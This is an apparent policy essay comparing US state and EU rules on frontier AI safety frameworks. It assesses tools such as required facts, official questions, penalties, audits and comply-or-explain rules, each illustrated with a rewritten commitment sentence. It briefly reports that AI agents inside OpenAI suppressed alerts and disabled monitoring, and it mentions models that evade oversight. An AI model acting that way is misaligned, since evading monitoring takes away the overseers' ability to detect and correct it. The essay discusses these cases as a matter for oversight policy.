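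Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Using a company's admissions against it is normal in litigation, and the public benefits from a case built on solid facts. But other developers may conclude that candid reports are risky, which is a more concrete version of the LessWrong reader's objection.

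Subpoena power doesn't guarantee quick access to documents. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI had responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Even so, Bonta was able to sue without first proving scienter from the outside, which an investor would have to do before seeing any internal files.

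In the same month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other private organisations also used the Unfair Competition Law, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for a court order but not damages. Their complaint's introduction focuses more on the technology's danger than on particular false statements. Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, so the companies will probably challenge the groups' right to sue. If courts find that the groups can sue, developers could face lawsuits over their safety practices from people who can't seek fines under SB 53.

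### New York's rule

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to justify material changes within 30 days. Pao and colleagues describe its ban on materially false or misleading statements as applying to what developers report to the state, including confidential summaries of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

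Officials may be better able than the public to notice a misleading report, because they can ask for details and compare developers. But outsiders can't check a confidential report, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how closely officials read it. Because the deadline is short, some early reports will contain honest mistakes. A developer that operates in both states will have to keep its confidential account in New York consistent with its public one in California, and any difference could become evidence in a lawsuit.

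## Which tools regulators could use on AI safety frameworks

SEC staff can keep questioning a company's 10-K until they are satisfied. No state official in the US clearly has the same power over an AI safety framework, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone in California's government to read one. EU officials can do more, and New York officials may soon be able to as well.

### Who can question a framework today

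Under California's SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, a large developer publishes its framework on its own website without needing anyone's approval. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious safety incidents, and it receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but it cannot reject a framework or order changes to one. The Attorney General can sue a developer whose framework omits a required topic, but a vague paragraph on that topic would probably be enough to comply.

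ARI complains that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these, because the employees SB 53 protects work on serious risks and know what a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" means in practice.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, creates an office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office and the state's Attorney General will each enforce parts of the act against large developers (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*). Large developers will also contribute to the department's costs (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

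IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a power to make whatever rules the office needs to implement the act. The office could try to use this power to define what an adequate framework contains. A developer could object that a list of required figures adds to the act instead of implementing it, and a court might agree. Even a rule that survived this challenge would not let officials approve frameworks individually.

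Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US law to require large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor will be able to find that a developer broke its framework, but the developer will still write the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law otherwise closely mirrors California's. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as the third part of an apparently coordinated set with the laws of California and New York.

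The EU's AI Act goes further. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test models and ask a provider to take measures to comply. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and companies that sign it must give the AI Office their frameworks without redactions. If a framework falls short of the act's duties, the AI Office can press for changes, backed by a credible threat of fines. This is close to a power to order a rewrite, though officials have had little time to use it.

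### What a framework must cover

California and New York require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois framework covers similar subjects, including risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, governance, outside evaluation and internal use (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). Developers can probably write one document for all three states, so a stricter rule in New York could also improve what Californians read.

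The table pairs each of SB 53's ten topics with a fact that would let someone with access to the company's records check the text. The law doesn't require any of these facts.

| Topic in SB 53 | A fact that would make the text checkable |
|---|---|
| Use of standards and best practices | The name and version of each standard, and any parts the developer doesn't follow |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The test and the score that crosses the threshold |
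| Safeguards | The safeguards that each threshold triggers |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | The job title of the person who decides |
| Outside assessment | How many working days outside testers get |
| Updates to the framework | How many days' notice the public gets of a change |
| Security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make a model work | How often an outside team tests the security |
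| Response to serious safety incidents | The deadline for telling the chief executive |
| Internal governance | Who checks compliance, and how often |
| Risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight | How many such attempts staff found in the past year |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each topic, although the legislature's own findings in the same act call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers had also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

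The EU's code is more demanding. Signatories must define levels of risk in measurable terms and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. Outsiders can later compare a dated estimate with what happened.

How much detail regulators should demand depends on what frameworks are for. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, while the evidence they disclose helps governments write better rules later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had proposed this approach under the name "trust but verify". Under this approach, frameworks need a minimum level of detail, because they produce useful evidence only if someone can later find out what the developer did and whether it worked. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is too vague for that, even if the safeguards are excellent.

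The best argument for demanding less comes from John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, he argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular safeguards into law, but a weaker reason not to require particular facts about the safeguards a developer has chosen. For example, a rule could require a developer to state how long outsiders tested a model without setting a minimum testing period.

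### How specific published frameworks are

AI labs' safety disclosures were uneven before SB 53. Lawfare, a legal news site, wrote that Anthropic already published detailed risk assessments, while xAI was among the labs that had not followed best practice.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared frameworks more systematically in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The criteria measure good risk management as well as precise writing, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a framework is vague. But a company would commit itself most by giving a number or a definite condition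 on these two points.

The researchers also calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best existing practice on each criterion. The weakest developers could improve a great deal by copying the right passages, even though copying is usually part of the problem with boilerplate.

It is harder to tell whether frameworks became more specific once SB 53 applied. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document, and simply comparing it with the old voluntary policy would be misleading, because the two serve different purposes. OpenAI used one model's safety report to try to clarify a disputed passage of its framework, which suggests that some useful detail appears outside the framework.

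A researcher could take each developer's documents from December 2025 and December 2026 and count the commitments that include a number, a deadline or a named role. There are few enough documents to do this by hand, which would avoid the errors of software that counts every name as a specific fact. But any change would be hard to attribute to California's SB 53, because the EU's duties began in August 2025, only five months before SB 53's, and nearly every leading US developer is subject to both.

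### One vague promise and five questions

Suppose an invented AI developer's framework contains this commitment:

> We apply appropriate safeguards before deployment.

Each tool that regulators have used on companies' filings would change this sentence in a different way, or leave it much as it is. Five questions help to predict how useful the result would be:

- Do regulators have the power to use the tool?
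- Do they have the expertise and the information?
- Can anyone check the resulting text against facts?
- Does the tool reward vagueness?
- Does it work with only a handful of developers?

The last question matters because most of the evidence comes from hundreds or thousands of companies, while SB 53 probably requires fewer than ten to publish a framework.

The table gives verdicts for regulators in the three states as of December 2026.

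| Tool | Power | Expertise and information | Checkable text | Rewards vagueness | Few developers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-English rule | Possibly in New York | Yes | No | Slightly | Works | Little use |
| Instruction to avoid generic text | Possibly in New York | Partly | Rarely | Slightly | Works | Little use |
| List of topics | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Works | A start, but weak alone |
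| Required facts | Possibly in New York, otherwise needs a new law | Partly | Yes | No | Works | Among the best |
| Questions from officials | Can ask, but mostly can't compel changes | Partly | Often | No | Works very well | Among the best |
| Penalties for false statements | Yes | Partly, with subpoenas | Only if the text is specific | Yes | Works | Needed as a backstop |
| Protection for specific promises | Needs a new law | Partly | Yes, if well designed | No, if well designed | Works | Worth trying |
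| Outside audit | Illinois only | Auditors may have both | Only if the text is specific | Yes, unless auditors report untestable promises | Auditors may depend on one client | Good with an extra duty |
| Public persuasion | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Slightly | Works better than with hundreds | Helpful but weak |

These verdicts are judgements, and I would expect reasonable people to dispute several of them.

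 The verdicts on legal protection and audits are the least certain, because neither has a track record with AI safety frameworks.

### Rules about wording and topics

A plain-English rule would turn the commitment into something like this:

> We put the right protections in place before we release a model.

The sentence is friendlier but no easier to check. Advice from Pao and colleagues implies that plain wording can even weaken a promise if it replaces a term that has an agreed definition.

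An instruction to avoid generic statements, like the SEC's instruction on risk factors, might produce this:

> We apply appropriate safeguards before deployment to our general-purpose models, which customers use through our website and our programming interface.

The text now describes a particular company but contains the same promise. An official who objected would have to say what was still missing, which would amount to requiring a specific fact.

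SB 53's list of topics has a similar weakness. A developer can answer it in the law's own vocabulary:

> We assess each model's capabilities, apply mitigations based on the results, and review the adequacy of those mitigations as part of the decision to deploy.

This covers two of the ten topics and describes a sensible process, but almost any developer could publish it. Early reports of cyberattacks under the SEC's 2023 rule similarly borrowed from its wording. The list still has some value because it stops a developer from ignoring a whole subject, such as internal use.

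### Required facts

Suppose a rule made developers name, for each type of catastrophic risk, the test they use, the result that triggers extra safeguards, the time outside testers get and the person who approves the release. The developer would have to write something like this:

> If novices using a model complete more than 30% of the steps in our virology test, we do not release the model until two outside teams have each had the final version for 15 working days. Our head of safety must approve the release in writing.

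An investigator could check the developer's disclosure against test results, access logs and the signed approval. The rule would need to define its terms carefully, as a rule on disclosing staff turnover would. For example, if testers receive an early version of a model on 1 June and the final version on 15 June, and the developer releases it on 22 June, the testing period could be counted as three weeks or one. The early version may have lacked the safeguards they were meant to test.

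A developer could also choose a lax figure, such as one day. That would comply with a rule that only requires disclosure, but readers could compare it with other developers' figures. A state that wanted to prevent lax figures would have to set a minimum, which takes more expertise than requiring developers to disclose one.

California may go in that direction. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December a state legislator introduced AB 1, a bill that would strengthen enforcement of SB 53 and place outside evaluators inside developers (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Neither the recommendations nor the bill is law.

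Developers may challenge new requirements in court. xAI has tried to block a different California law, which makes developers publish information about their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend that law, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality, but xAI appealed. A state will find it easier to defend a disclosure requirement if it can explain who would use the information.

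### Questions from officials

An official could write to the developer and ask how long outside testers had with the model it released in March, and what it changed because of their findings. The first reply might be a small revision:

> We apply appropriate safeguards, including outside testing, before deployment.

If the official asked again, the developer might offer this:

> Outside teams had 12 working days with the model we released in March, and before releasing it we fixed two weaknesses they found. We will give outside teams at least 12 working days with any model in the same risk category.

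Review suits a small industry. The SEC has about one reviewer for every 25 companies, so its staff read few filings in full. A state team of four covering eight developers would have one reviewer for every two developers. The team could read every framework closely, compare it with the transparency report for each new model, and write to every developer instead of hoping that a letter to one would influence the rest.

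Finding the four people would be harder because the field is small, as the list of contributors to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues shows. Since working on the report, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state can evidently recruit some experts, but it competes for them with the companies it oversees.

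Officials who review frameworks would also need access to the summaries of internal risks, which are the best material for spotting a vague passage that hides a known problem. The law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so the reviewers would have to be among those staff.

Any official can send a letter, but the main weakness of this tool is that a developer in California can ignore it unless the Attorney General follows up with a subpoena or a lawsuit. New York's office will be in a better position because developers will know that it can respond to poor answers by proposing a rule.

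Publishing the questions and answers would help other developers and the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law, but the exemption does not list letters about a published framework. The office's annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will be less useful because the law requires the information in it to be anonymous and aggregated. There are so few developers that almost any detail could identify the company, so the office may have to write the report in generic terms.

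### Penalties and legal protection

A lawyer worried about California's ban on false statements might edit the commitment like this:

> We aim to apply safeguards that we consider appropriate before deployment.

If a developer rewrote a commitment as an aim or an opinion, the state would have to show that the developer had no such aim or did not hold that opinion. Fines for breaking a framework also encourage developers to replace commitments with aims, which are hard to break. Regulators still need penalties to make specific commitments more reliable, since otherwise a developer could promise testers 15 working days and give them five. But penalties don't encourage developers to write specific commitments in the first place.

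Legal protection could, if lawmakers designed it well. A copy of the 1995 safe harbour for forecasts would probably produce a list of warnings:

> We expect to apply appropriate safeguards before deployment. They may fail because of new methods of attack, capabilities our tests did not detect, human error or other events.

SB 53's existing exception for reasonable, good-faith statements doesn't reward detail either, because a developer can defend a vague word like "appropriate" as reasonable more easily than it can defend a number that turns out to be wrong.

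Lawmakers could instead protect developers that make a precise promise, miss it and admit this before releasing the model. The commitment might then become:

> Two outside teams each get 15 working days with the final version. If we give them less time, we will publish the reason and the approving manager's name before the release.

A vague promise could not earn this protection, because nobody could tell when the developer had missed it, so precise promises would become legally safer. Developers might treat the protection as permission to skip tests whenever a competitor was about to release a model. Lawmakers could limit how often a developer may use it, and deny it to developers that hide test results. Even so, British companies' poor explanations for departing from the governance code suggest that someone would have to read developers' reasons and object to bad ones.

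### Outside auditors

An auditor who checks compliance with the original commitment could honestly write this:

> In our opinion, the company complied with its framework in all material respects.

A developer with a vague framework would easily pass this audit. When Illinois lawmakers debated the audit requirement, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet objected that it would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Her objection is reasonable for promises like this one.

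A state could turn this problem to its advantage by making auditors list the promises they could not test:

> The framework promises "appropriate safeguards". We could not test this promise, because the company has not said what would make a safeguard appropriate.

A developer would not want this paragraph to appear every year, and could remove it only by setting a standard. The auditor would not have to reveal secrets or judge whether the standard was strict enough. This seems the easiest change regulators could make to audits, though there is no evidence yet on how developers would react.

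This tool depends on auditors being willing to write the paragraph. American financial auditors already have reasons to avoid upsetting their clients, and AI auditors may have more. An auditor with only three clients could lose a third of its income if one left. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers.

Auditors may also lack competence. Illinois senator John Curran complained that an early version of the bill would have let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor, though later amendments clarified who qualifies. California is trying to build a supply of qualified auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system of AI auditing. A California State Assembly analysis of one proposal describes a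 commission that would publish two sets of standards for auditors, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for best practice. The stricter set could include a test for vague commitments.

### Public persuasion

A regulator could also publish good examples and criticise bad ones, as the FRC does. A developer that wanted to appear cooperative at no cost might write this:

> In line with industry best practice, we apply appropriate safeguards before deployment.

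Persuasion may work somewhat better on AI developers than on British listed companies. A regulator can rank every developer on a single page, newspapers would report the ranking, and some of the developers' employees and customers care about safety. But persuasion would have the least effect on a developer that doesn't mind a bad reputation, and its framework may be the one that most needs improvement.

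A comply-or-explain rule would give the regulator more to work with. If the state recommended 15 working days of outside testing, a developer that gave less would have to write something like this:

> We gave outside testers five working days instead of the recommended 15, because the same teams tested a larger version of this model in June.

The recommended number makes it obvious what the developer has to explain. Readers may still disagree about whether the reason is good enough.

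### Objections to demanding detail

Developers may respond to demands for precision by promising less. A company that would have given testers 20 days might promise only ten, to be sure of keeping its promise, and then give them only ten. Requiring developers to disclose specific facts stops them from omitting the subject but not from lowering the figure. SB 53 also gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to their framework. On one reading, a developer could shorten its testing period on 1 March, release a model on 3 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. A rule that changes take effect only after publication would prevent this.

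Regulators would do better to ask companies for facts about the past as well as promises. A statement such as "Outside testers had 20 working days with this model" doesn't commit the company to anything for the next model, so the company has less reason to fear making it. If the transparency reports that SB 53 already requires gave the number of days, readers would notice a drop from 20 to 10 even if the company had never promised either number in its framework.

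A framework should not include details that would help attackers, such as which words a filter blocks or which employees can copy a model's weights. But attackers gain little from knowing how long a test lasted or who approved a release, and those facts would make many commitments checkable. When an important detail is sensitive, the developer can give it to officials and publish a summary. SB 53 lets developers redact sensitive passages but doesn't require them to send the full text to anyone. California could follow the EU's code and require developers to give the complete framework to at least one official.

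Required items can also go out of date, which is a more serious problem for AI than for executive pay. A test that identifies dangerous models today may be too easy next year. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review some of its definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. AB 1 would already lower the computing threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring the developer to name its test and passing score without prescribing either. Facts such as the length of a test and the role of the person who approves a release should stay relevant for longer. New York's office could also update a list of required items by making a rule, which is usually quicker than passing a new law.

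The last objection is that developers would turn published questions into a template, as companies do with wording that a judge or an SEC reviewer has accepted. They probably would. How much this matters depends on the question. If officials ask a developer to "describe your approach to safeguards", every other developer can reuse its answer almost unchanged. If they ask how many working days outside testers had with the final version, the others can copy the sentence but will have to put in their own number.
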